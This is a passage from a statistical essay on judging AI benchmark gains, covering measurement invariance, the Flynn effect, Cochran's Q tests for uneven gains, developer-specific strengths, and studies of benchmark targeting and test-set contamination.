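| Separate abilities | Only tests of that skill improve |

Studying change over time is one way to separate such explanations. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and visual reasoning puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who started out better at either skill gained more in the other. Mutualism predicts this, while a simple g theory has no direct links between the two skills. A statistical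 model of mutualism also fitted the data far better than one based on g, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

Two tests on two occasions provide limited evidence for choosing between theories of intelligence, and something the study did not measure, such as schooling, might have affected both skills. The method is also hard to apply to AI because a new release is often a different model rather than a later stage of the same one, and its developer may have changed dozens of things at once. Experiments that train a model on one known task can test the predictions in the table more directly.

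*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* suggests looking at the shape of the data. If a few factors determine the expected scores on many tests, those scores should lie on a flat surface with few dimensions. Thomson's theory imposes no such limit if there are more abilities than tests. Chance errors move scores off the surface, but an evaluator could reduce them by running each AI model many times. Skills specific to a single test also move scores off the surface, and repeated runs would not remove their effect, so the approach might still fail to distinguish the theories.

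### When a score keeps its meaning

A rise in score is evidence of a rise in ability only if the relationship between score and ability has stayed the same. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. If two groups are equally good at arithmetic but one is less fluent in the language of the test, that group will score lower on word problems, and the same score will indicate different levels of arithmetic ability in the two groups.

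The relationship between a test score and an ability is often written as:

score = intercept + loading × ability + specific part

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero, and analysts usually set zero at the average ability of one group. If the intercepts and loadings are the same in both groups, and the specific parts average zero in each, the groups' average scores on each test differ by that test's loading times the difference in average ability.

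The math, science and coding tests from the previous section have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so scores should rise by that many standard deviations when general ability rises by 1. If coding scores instead rise by 1.5 standard deviations, general ability accounts for 0.7 standard deviations of the rise, and the other 0.8 is a change in the intercept. New models then score 0.8 standard deviations higher in coding than old models with the same general ability. Psychologists call this uniform bias because the difference is the same at every level of ability.

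The usual test is a confirmatory factor analysis of both groups together. The analyst requires first the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal in the two groups, and checks whether the fit gets much worse. Kievit and colleagues did this for the same people at two testing sessions, and the fit worsened little enough for them to treat the scores as comparable.

Passing this test does not establish that a single ability improved, because separate training for each of the three benchmarks could also produce gains of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the models fail the test because of an extra gain in coding, the coding gain overstates the gain in general ability, though the new models may really be better at coding.

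### The rise in IQ scores

The Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over generations, is a useful precedent because the gains were large and people disagreed about what had improved. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five datasets. Three were Dutch: scores on an adult intelligence test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from earlier studies. Wicherts and colleagues concluded that measurement invariance between generations was untenable, and they found uniform bias in some but not all subtests.

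Increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure therefore cannot explain the whole pattern of gains. On some subtests, a person could score higher than someone of the same ability who was born earlier. But ability may also have really increased, since other subtests showed no such bias.

Other researchers have used a simpler method, which Jensen popularized. They correlate subtests' gains with their loadings on g. If general intelligence caused the gains, subtests with higher loadings should have larger gains. A meta-analysis by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, covering more than 17,000 people, found a correlation of −0.38, so gains tended to be larger on subtests with lower loadings. Armstrong and Woodley (2014), who cite this result, conclude that the Flynn effect is probably largely environmental. They also treat Wicherts and colleagues' findings as evidence that the gains do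 not reflect g. That seems too strong, because only some subtests were biased.

The correlation between gains and loadings can be very misleading. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and general ability rises by half a standard deviation. The gains are then 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and their correlation with the loadings is exactly 1. Now suppose that training for one particular test adds another 0.40 to its gain:

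| Test that gets the extra training | Gains on the four tests | Correlation with loadings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 1.00 |
| The one with the lowest loading | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.70 | −0.58 |
| The one with the highest loading | 0.85, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.87 |

General ability rose by the same amount in all three cases. In the second, the negative correlation would suggest it had not risen. In the third, the high correlation would hide the extra training. The method doesn't estimate intercepts, so it cannot separate a rise in ability from a change in a single test.

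The correlation between gains and loadings is also imprecise when there are few tests. With ten tests whose gains and loadings are unrelated, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.63 about 5% of the time. Testing more people or models makes each gain more precise but does not add tests. Even a reliable positive correlation would not establish a single cause. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that their mutualism model, which contains no general ability, also explains why tests with high loadings are more strongly related to other variables.

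### What targeting does to a benchmark

Targeted training for a benchmark usually breaks invariance, since it raises a model's score above what its general ability would predict. The benchmark then no longer measures that model's general ability the way it did for earlier models. If the evaluator keeps using the old loadings, the estimate of general ability will also be wrong.

How much a targeted gain raises the estimate of general ability depends on the benchmark. Suppose targeting raises a model's coding score by 1.5 standard deviations and changes nothing else. With the loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the standard regression method raises the model's estimated general ability by 0.26. If the developer had targeted the math test instead, the estimate would have risen by 0.89, because the method gives the most weight to the test with the highest loading. Targeting therefore distorts the estimate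 most when it is aimed at the benchmark that had been the best guide to general ability.

When many developers target the same benchmark, the effect depends on who does it and how much:

- If they all gain the same amount, only the intercept changes. The benchmark still ranks current models correctly but exaggerates their lead over older ones.
- If the amount varies and has nothing to do with general ability, the loading falls. For the coding test, targeting with a standard deviation of 1 would reduce the loading from 0.70 to 0.49.
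- If the developers of stronger models also do more targeting, the loading can rise. If each additional standard deviation of general ability comes with an extra half point from targeting, measured in the coding test's original standard deviations, its loading goes up to 0.86.

A high loading is therefore no guarantee that developers have left a benchmark alone.

Evaluators so far have few ways to check invariance in AI models. Krakauer tracked the loadings of four benchmarks while adding models in order of release, and called the general factor "structurally invariant" because the loadings hardly changed. But each new model was added to all the earlier ones, so the loadings had little room to change. Stable loadings are also only half of invariance, because targeting can change a benchmark's intercept without affecting its loading.

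Krakauer's comparison of separate periods suggests that some relationships between benchmarks did change. After removing each period's general factor, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 0.13 among those released over the following six months. Krakauer again attributes the drop to specialization. But each period had at most eight models, and there were ten pairs of benchmarks to compare, so one large change could easily be due to chance.

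A proper test of invariance would need dozens of models in each group, all scored on the same benchmarks. An evaluator with a single new release can only check whether that model's scores depart from the pattern in other models by more than such scores normally do.

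## Testing whether one model's gains are unusually uneven

A model's measured gains would differ from benchmark to benchmark even if it had improved uniformly, because each benchmark has a limited number of questions. An evaluator can use Cochran's Q to check whether the gains differ by more than this. Medical researchers use the same statistic to check whether trials of the same treatment agree.

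### Calculating Q

The evaluator converts each gain to logits and works out its standard error from the two scores and the number of questions. The next step is to estimate how much the model's general level rose. If gᵢ is the gain on benchmark i, sᵢ its standard error and αᵢ the benchmark's slope, the best estimate of the rise is:

G = Σ(αᵢgᵢ/sᵢ²) / Σ(αᵢ²/sᵢ²)

The predicted gain on each benchmark is αᵢG, and the residual is the actual gain minus the predicted one. Dividing each residual by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up gives Q:

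Q = Σ((gᵢ − αᵢG)/sᵢ)²

Suppose two models each took five tests with equal slopes, and every gain has a standard error of 0.20. That is about right for a 200-question test on which the old and new models both score near 50%. Because the slopes and standard errors are equal, each model's predicted gain on every test is its average gain.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average | Q |
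|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 38 |

Model B's residuals are 1.10, −0.30, −0.20, −0.35 and −0.25. Dividing them by 0.20 gives 5.5, −1.5, −1, −1.75 and −1.25, and the squares of these values add up to about 38.

If the differences came only from sampling noise, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of tests. It would average 4 and exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. Model A's Q is far below 9.5. Noise alone would produce a Q as high as Model B's in about one in ten million releases.

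Model A's gains are more even than expected, since Q would be this low by chance less than 3% of the time. A value this low may mean that the standard errors are too large, because both models answer the same questions and some of the chance errors in their scores cancel out.

Ignoring differences in slope can produce a high Q even when a model has improved uniformly. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A model that rises 10 points on the index should therefore gain 0.8 logits on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI. Suppose a suite has four tests with WeirdML's slope and one with ARC-AGI's. An evaluator who treated the slopes as equal would get a Q of about 34 for this model, even though its improvement was uniform.

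### Allowing for ordinary unevenness

Sampling noise is only part of the normal variation in gains. Gains also vary because training data covers some subjects better than others and new methods help more with some tasks, even when nobody is targeting a benchmark. Small differences in testing add to this variation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that rerunning the same test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5. Near a score of 50%, 5 points is 0.2 logits, the same as the standard error in the example.

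The evaluator can include this ordinary unevenness by giving it a standard deviation, τ, and replacing sᵢ² with sᵢ² + τ² in the formulas. Model B's result then depends on the size of τ:

| Ordinary spread (τ), in logits | Model B's Q | Chance of a Q at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.3 | 11.7 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 26% |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level when τ reaches about 0.35. The evaluator can't determine from Model B's scores alone whether τ is above or below that value.

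The test result is just as sensitive to the assumed ordinary spread for GPT-6 Astra, whose five gains were 0.84, 1.16, 0.07, 0.31 and 0.02 logits. The gain on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 0.48. If the other four have standard errors of 0.20 and all the slopes are equal, Q is about 24 with no ordinary spread but only 7.5 with a spread of 0.3. Gains that look very uneven in a table may therefore be normal for a new release.

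### Estimating the spread from past releases

Past releases are the natural reference, each compared with its own predecessor on the same benchmarks. For each release, the evaluator calculates the residuals as before and sums their squares without dividing by the standard errors. With five benchmarks, equal slopes and equal standard errors, the expected sum is 4(s² + τ²).

Suppose five past releases have sums of 0.40, 0.55, 0.30, 0.75 and 0.50. Their average is 0.50, and dividing that by 4 gives a variance of 0.125. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.04 leaves 0.085, so τ is about 0.29. With that value of τ, Model B's gains would be significantly uneven.

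However, five releases are too few to estimate τ precisely. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.47, which includes values that would reverse the conclusion. With fifty releases and the same average, the interval would run from 0.25 to 0.34, and Model B's gains would be significant throughout that range.

The past releases should also have improved by about as much as the new one, because errors in the estimated slopes throw off the predicted gains more when a model improves more. If the evaluator uses a slope of 1 and the true slope is 1.3, the predicted gain is off by 0.15 logits for a rise of 0.5 but by 0.45 for a rise of 1.5.

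The test can only show that a release is more uneven than its peers. If developers targeted one benchmark or another in many of the past releases, the ordinary spread already includes the effects of that targeting, and a new release whose developer did the same will not stand out.

Some benchmarks vary more than others, but estimating a separate spread for each is unreliable when few models have scores on a benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reports that the estimated variance can then be far too small, which makes an ordinary gain on that benchmark look extraordinary. If the true spread is 0.4 logits but the estimate is 0.1, a residual of 0.4 goes from one standard deviation to four. Epoch AI reduces this risk in its index by estimating the noise levels of all the benchmarks together, so that the estimates for those with few scores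 also draw on data from the rest.

With enough releases, an evaluator could also separate the sources of unevenness. Hardy and colleagues divided up the variation in scores using a statistical model that includes interactions, such as one between benchmark and contributor. That interaction measures how far a contributor's models tend to depart from their usual level on particular benchmarks.

### How large the spread might be

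Most published figures describe how far scores, rather than gains, depart from their predicted values. For its index, Epoch AI initially assumes that a typical benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around a predicted score of 50%, then adjusts this to fit the data. The initial figure equals 0.4 logits and includes sampling noise.

Actual scores suggest a similar figure for at least one benchmark. In a table from Epoch AI, seven entries with FrontierMath scores have index values between 141.8 and 144.3, so their general levels are almost the same. The entries cover four models, three of which appear at two reasoning settings each. Their FrontierMath scores range from 10% to 20%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 logits.

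Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 new models from five known scores each, using only data from before each model came out. The median error was 4.83 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 7 points, or 0.29 logits for a score near 50%. But a few errors were much larger than a bell curve would produce, so a chi-squared threshold would probably raise too many false alarms. An evaluator with many past releases can avoid this by calculating Q for each of them and counting how many of those values exceed the new model's.

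To get from scores to gains, the evaluator needs to know how far a model's strengths and weaknesses carry over from its predecessor. If both models' scores have a spread of 0.4 logits and their residuals have a correlation of ρ, the gains have a spread of 0.4 × √(2(1 − ρ)):

| Correlation between old and new residuals | Spread of gains, including sampling noise | Model B's Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 4.8 |
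| 0.5 | 0.40 | 9.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 19 |

Model B's gains are therefore significantly uneven only if the correlation is about 0.5 or higher. A correlation that high seems plausible for successive models from one company, but less so when the company has changed its training methods.

A single value of τ is only an approximation. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that uses residuals from Epoch AI's index to estimate each benchmark's noise, notes that scores tend to vary less near the floor and ceiling than in the middle. But when scores are converted to logits, they can vary more near the extremes. Under Epoch AI's formula, a standard deviation of 10 points at a predicted score of 50% shrinks to 6 points at 90%, while in logits it rises from 0.4 to 0.67. Tests near saturation may therefore need a larger τ.

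### Small suites and related tests

Even with a good estimate of τ, Q can easily fail to detect targeting. With five tests, standard errors of 0.20 and an ordinary spread of 0.3, targeting has to add about 1.4 logits to the gain on one test for Q to exceed the threshold 80% of the time. An increase of that size would raise a score from 50% to 80%. A Q below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a developer targeted none of the tests.

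Adding tests to the suite doesn't make Q better at detecting targeting of a single test. With 20 tests, the targeting would have to add about 1.7 logits to be detected, because Q also includes the noise from the other 19. The extra tests still help estimate the general level of gains and identify which gain differs from it.

The chi-squared threshold also assumes that the tests' residuals are independent, which is unlikely for tests in the same field. Epoch AI's median correlations between benchmarks, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, allow a rough estimate of how correlated the residuals are. If a general factor accounts for the 0.68, it leaves 0.32 of each test's variance unexplained. Tests in the same category share a further 0.11 of the variance (0.79 − 0.68), so their residuals would have a correlation of about 0.34 (0.11 / 0.32).

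Shared residuals lead to false alarms. As an extreme case, suppose a suite has three coding tests and three math tests, and the residuals within each subject are always identical. The evaluator estimates the ordinary spread from past releases but treats the six residuals as independent. Ignoring sampling noise, Q would exceed its 5% threshold about 14% of the time. To correct for this, the evaluator can average the gains within each subject and compare the averages. The evaluator can also estimate the correlations between residuals and include them in the calculation, but this requires many more past releases.

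### When the target raises the estimated general level

Model B's average gain of 0.50 is a misleading measure of its general improvement because it includes the large gain on Test 1. Scores on the other four tests rose by an average of only 0.225. Using 0.50 as the estimate of general improvement makes Test 1's residual too small and the other four residuals negative, as if the developer had neglected those tests.

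The evaluator can avoid this by predicting each gain from the other tests only. Test 1's residual then rises from 1.10 to 1.375. Zhu applied this approach to scores. For each benchmark of professional work or tool use, Zhu predicted the results of 96 model configurations from the other eleven benchmarks in the suite. Zhu re-estimated the factors each time so that the benchmark being predicted did not influence its own prediction.

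Leaving out one test is not enough if the developer targeted several. Suppose a model gains 1.1 on two targeted tests and 0.1 on three others. When the evaluator leaves out one targeted test, the other still raises the predicted gain to 0.35, and the residual is 0.75. Leaving out both raises the residual for each to 1.0. Zhu describes withholding all the economic benchmarks at once as a sharper test, but the study did not do this.

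Zhu's results also show that residuals depend on how many factors the evaluator uses. Three factors predicted the economic benchmarks better than one, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. No standard criterion supported keeping three factors, but two, four and five also did better than one. The advantage held for the linear prediction methods, which worked best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. A model with a common type of specialization may therefore look unusual when the evaluator uses one factor but ordinary with three.

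### Looking for an outlier after seeing the gains

Q measures unevenness of any kind, but people usually suspect one particular gain. With an ordinary spread of 0.4, Test 1's residual of 1.375 has a standard error of 0.5, so it is 2.75 standard errors from zero. If the evaluator had chosen Test 1 in advance, the chance of a residual at least that far from zero would be 0.6%.

If the evaluator chose Test 1 because it had the largest gain, this probability is too low. A simple correction is to multiply it by the number of tests, which gives 3% for Test 1. That is still significant, although Q was not significant with the same ordinary spread. Searching for a single outlier is more sensitive than Q when there is only one.

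With this correction, Model B's first gain remains significant up to an ordinary spread of 0.43, compared with 0.35 for Q. If the evaluator had named the test in advance, the gain would remain significant up to 0.59. It therefore helps to write down, before the scores come out, which tests a developer is most likely to have targeted. Anyone who checks 40 releases a year at a 5% threshold should also expect about two false alarms a year.

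### What residuals show about developers

Models from the same company often have similar residuals. The clearest published example is "Claudiness", the borderline-significant second component in Epoch AI's data. These seven benchmarks make up more than 80% of its total weight:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
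| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Understanding physics from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Claude models score highest on this component, so they tend to be stronger at agent tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would predict. The lists of the top and bottom five models are weaker evidence than they appear because some of the models are closely related. Two of the top five are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart, and three of the bottom five belong to OpenAI's GPT-4o family. Epoch AI also filled in a model's missing scores using the five most similar models. For a Claude model, these may often be other Claude models, which would make the family look more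 alike than it is.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a similar difference on individual tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. Their data overlap heavily with the data behind Epoch AI's second component, so the two findings are not independent.

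A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, estimates a model's capability in a whole field. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates the model's capability using only the tests in that field. If a model has a math index of 160 and a general index of 155, its math scores are typical of a model with a general index of 160. The gap understates the specialization because the math tests also count toward the general index. A field needs only two tests, in which case half of the random resamples behind the uncertainty interval contain only one of them.

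Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used this method and found that Claude's advantage in software engineering had lasted through most generations. Claude's weakness in math may be disappearing, since the math indexes of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within 1 point of their general indexes.

A lasting strength in software engineering largely cancels out when an evaluator compares a Claude model with its predecessor. If a release closes the gap in math, however, its abilities become more even, but its gains will be uneven because the math gain will be unusually large.

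Ordinary variation can easily look like a change in a developer's strategy. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) fitted a line that predicts GPQA Diamond scores from SWE-bench Verified scores for 34 models. Anthropic's models averaged 6.9 points below the line and Google's averaged 5.5 above it. The paper calls a model coding-rich or reasoning-rich if it is more than 5 points from the line. But the residuals have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so if they followed a bell curve, more than half of all models would get one of these labels.

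Amin highlights Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13.1 points below the line, as the largest shift toward coding in the group, and interprets the next example, Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.5 points above the line, as a recovery. But Sonnet 4.6 is within the study's 95% prediction interval of ±16.2 points, and about four of 34 models should be at least 13.1 points from the line by chance. Changing only GPT-5.4's reasoning setting moved its residual by 7.8 points, so differences in settings could account for much of a shift this size. With only two tests, a negative residual could also mean either strong coding or weak science.

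### Reading an uneven pattern

Once an evaluator has established that gains are unusually uneven, the next question is which tests rose together. Specialization in a field should raise all the tests in that field, while gaming one test should raise only that test. Suppose two models have these gains in logits:

| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Coding 3 | Math | Science | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
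| Specialized model | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model tuned for one test | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Both models have an average gain of 0.60, and with standard errors of 0.20 their Q values are nearly equal, at 25 and 24. The evaluator can distinguish them by splitting the sum of squares into a part between the coding tests and the other tests and a part within each group. For the specialized model, 96% of the unevenness is between the groups. For the model tuned for one test, 79% is within them, nearly all of it among the coding tests.

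Before suspecting the developer, the evaluator should rerun the test that stands out and check that both models were tested on the same version, with the same software and settings. The evaluator should also recheck the slope, especially if few earlier models have scores on the benchmark.

The split between groups is misleading if the three coding tests are near copies of one another, since gaming one can then raise the scores on all three. Conversely, a useful new skill will look like gaming if only one benchmark measures it.

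The size of a residual does not show how the developer raised the score. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a controlled training study, found that training on benchmark-adjacent data can inflate a score as much as training on the test itself.

An evaluator who has results for individual questions can also look for unevenness inside a benchmark. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a measure called Harmony, which scores from 0 to 1 how evenly a model performs across groups of similar questions. They found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a science test, so a model could raise its overall score mainly by improving at biology.

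Harmony is less useful for measuring the size of the unevenness, because it adjusts to the typical spread between a model's groups. A model that scores 65%, 68%, 70%, 72% and 75% on five equal groups of questions would get the same value as one that scores 45%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%, although the second model's scores are five times as spread out.

In the same study, larger models performed less evenly than smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families, but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families, so broad growth may not make performance more even. Releases from other families may therefore give the wrong reference spread for a new model, even if they are recent and improved by a similar amount.

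## What gains look like when the training target is known

When a company releases a model, outsiders can only guess what caused its gains. Researchers who choose the training data know the cause, so they can measure how far the effects of narrow training spread.

### Training on one kind of coding work

Shibaev and colleagues tested seven public models, including Skywork-SWE, that developers had trained further on the bug-fixing task in SWE-bench. In the three Django tests, models had to write a missing function from its description, complete a half-written function, or find and repair a corrupted one, respectively. The table also includes LiveCodeBench and shows each model's change from its base model in percentage points. A label such as 32B means 32 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

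| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing functions | Completing functions | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
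| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench. On the other four tests, 18 scores fell and 10 rose, and six of the increases were in writing functions. If the training had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, 18 or more would still fall about 9% of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence that the training did harm, but much better evidence that a large gain on SWE-bench can leave closely related skills roughly unchanged. OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, which sometimes failed to follow instructions, had the largest losses.

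SWE-agent-LM-32B had the largest gain on SWE-bench. In logits, its results look like this:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Writing functions | Completing functions | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| After training | 40.2% | 66.6% | 55.2% | 40.1% | 25.2% |
| Gain in logits | 2.19 | 0.11 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Standard error | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

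The gain on SWE-bench is about 11 standard errors from zero, and the other changes are all within two. The Q statistic would flag this model even if gains ordinarily had a spread of 0.4 logits.

However, differences in how the models were tested weaken the comparison. Shibaev and colleagues took the SWE-bench scores from other papers, in which agent software let the models search and edit a project over many steps. Their own tests used no such software and gave each model one attempt per problem. The base model's 7.0% may partly reflect trouble with the agent software, so some of the gain could come from better tool use, which would also help with other agent work.

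Shibaev and colleagues' own training experiments avoid this problem because they tested every task in the same way. They trained a 7B and a 32B model on about 3,200 examples of one Django task at a time. All six trained models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tests, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in 5. The 7B model trained to complete functions gained 13 points on that task but lost 33 on writing functions, because it had overfitted to the output format.

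### Aiming at ten tests at once

Developers can also aim at benchmarks from the start of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to the practice questions, not the test questions, of chosen benchmarks. It kept the top tenth of the text, trained 7B models on it, and compared the results with those from DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter that favors explanations and answers to instructions.

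| Target of the document selection | Average on 10 standard tests | Average on 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 standard tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Explanations and answers (DCLM-Baseline) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model trained to target the ten standard tests beat DCLM-Baseline on nine of them and scored only half a point lower on the tenth, MMLU. On the 39 other tests, it came third, 2.1 points behind DCLM-Baseline. Anyone who saw only the first ten scores would probably conclude that the model was better in general, because those tests cover factual knowledge, common sense and language understanding.

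As expected, the model aimed at the 39 tests did best on them. Its score on the ten standard tests is more informative, because it matched DCLM-Baseline there without being aimed at any of them. The variety of its targets seems to be the reason. Increasing the number of target benchmarks from one to five did not improve scores on the ten standard tests, but scores rose steadily as more were added beyond five.

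In shorter training runs, the researchers aimed at one benchmark at a time, and scores on related tests rose together. The model aimed at WinoGrande, the common-sense test, scored 75.7% on Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, and the model aimed at Lambada did no better. The same WinoGrande model scored only 27.7% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while the model aimed at MMLU scored 53.0%. A gain on two related tests therefore does not show that the developer worked on the whole field.

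### Training on imitations of a test

Benchmark-adjacent data can have a similar effect after the main training. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* measures this with an Inflation Score, which compares accuracy on a benchmark with accuracy on a held-out set that requires the same capability:

Inflation Score = (benchmark − held-out accuracy) with the extra data − (benchmark − held-out accuracy) without it

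Suppose a model would score 60% on the benchmark and 58% on the held-out set without the extra data, but scores 80% and 66% with it. The difference between the benchmark and held-out scores grows from 2 to 14 points, so the Inflation Score is 12. The other 8 points of the 20-point benchmark gain also appear on the held-out set.

The subtraction allows for one set being harder than the other, but the two sets still need to start at about the same score. If a broad improvement of 1 logit raises the benchmark from 50% to 73% and the held-out set from 88% to 95%, the Inflation Score is about 16 even though the training targeted neither set.

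The study also introduces Factory-GSM, a rewritten version of the grade-school math test GSM8K that keeps the steps of each solution but changes the setting of the problem. Models that had trained on imitations of GSM8K did substantially worse on it, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts specific to the original test. The researchers then audited 46 open models and found similar patterns. The audit cannot establish the cause as firmly as an experiment, because the researchers did not choose what those models trained on.

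Near-duplicates are closer to the test than imitations, since each is an actual test question in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, trained the open model Olmo 3 on either exact copies or near-duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives results for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The related benchmark for MuSR is TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, and the one for MBPP is HumanEval.

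| Training data | Questions trained on | Other half of the benchmark | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: near-duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: near-duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model gained more than 20 points on questions it had never seen, but it gained almost nothing on TrueDetective. A developer who kept half of MuSR secret would have seen the same gain on the secret half and might have taken it for real progress in reasoning.

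By contrast, training on near-duplicates of MBPP problems raised scores on the related benchmark by 11.7 points, more than it raised scores on MBPP itself. Spiesberger and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that their near-duplicates were varied enough to require some generalization. The rise is only about two standard errors from zero, but it means that contamination from one test could raise scores on a whole family of tests. The model may also simply have become better at short programming problems.

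Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a share of near-duplicates that they considered realistic. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 examples in Olmo 3's training data were near-duplicates of any given MBPP problem. At that rate, 125 MuSR questions would have 500 near-duplicates in 10,000 training examples. Compared with training on clean data, training on this mixture raised scores on the other half of MuSR by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. However, the rate may be realistic for MBPP but not for MuSR. MBPP problems are so simple that programmers often write the same thing independently, but few people would independently write a MuSR mystery, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no near-duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data.

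### When the model has seen the questions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on text with between 0 and 3,162 exact copies of the MATH test set. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but at around 100, scores jumped to the maximum. The models solved almost none of the questions when the researchers reworded them or changed the numbers in them, however many copies the models had seen.

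These models had at most 344 million parameters, and without contamination they could hardly solve any MATH problems. Memorizing the solutions was their only way to score, so the experiment could not show whether a capable model would also learn something useful from the copies. Larger models benefited more from a given number of copies, but they lost that benefit sooner when trained further on fresh text.

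Evaluators can sometimes spot memorization by making a model's answers more random. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, scores fell by about half in models with little contamination and by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. Long solutions were especially affected because one wrong word can keep the model from reciting the rest.

Current models also recite test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four open base models keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question. Some went on to write other questions from the same test, with the official answers, though none of this was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA in this way.

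The study then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong:

| Model | Original average | Recited questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

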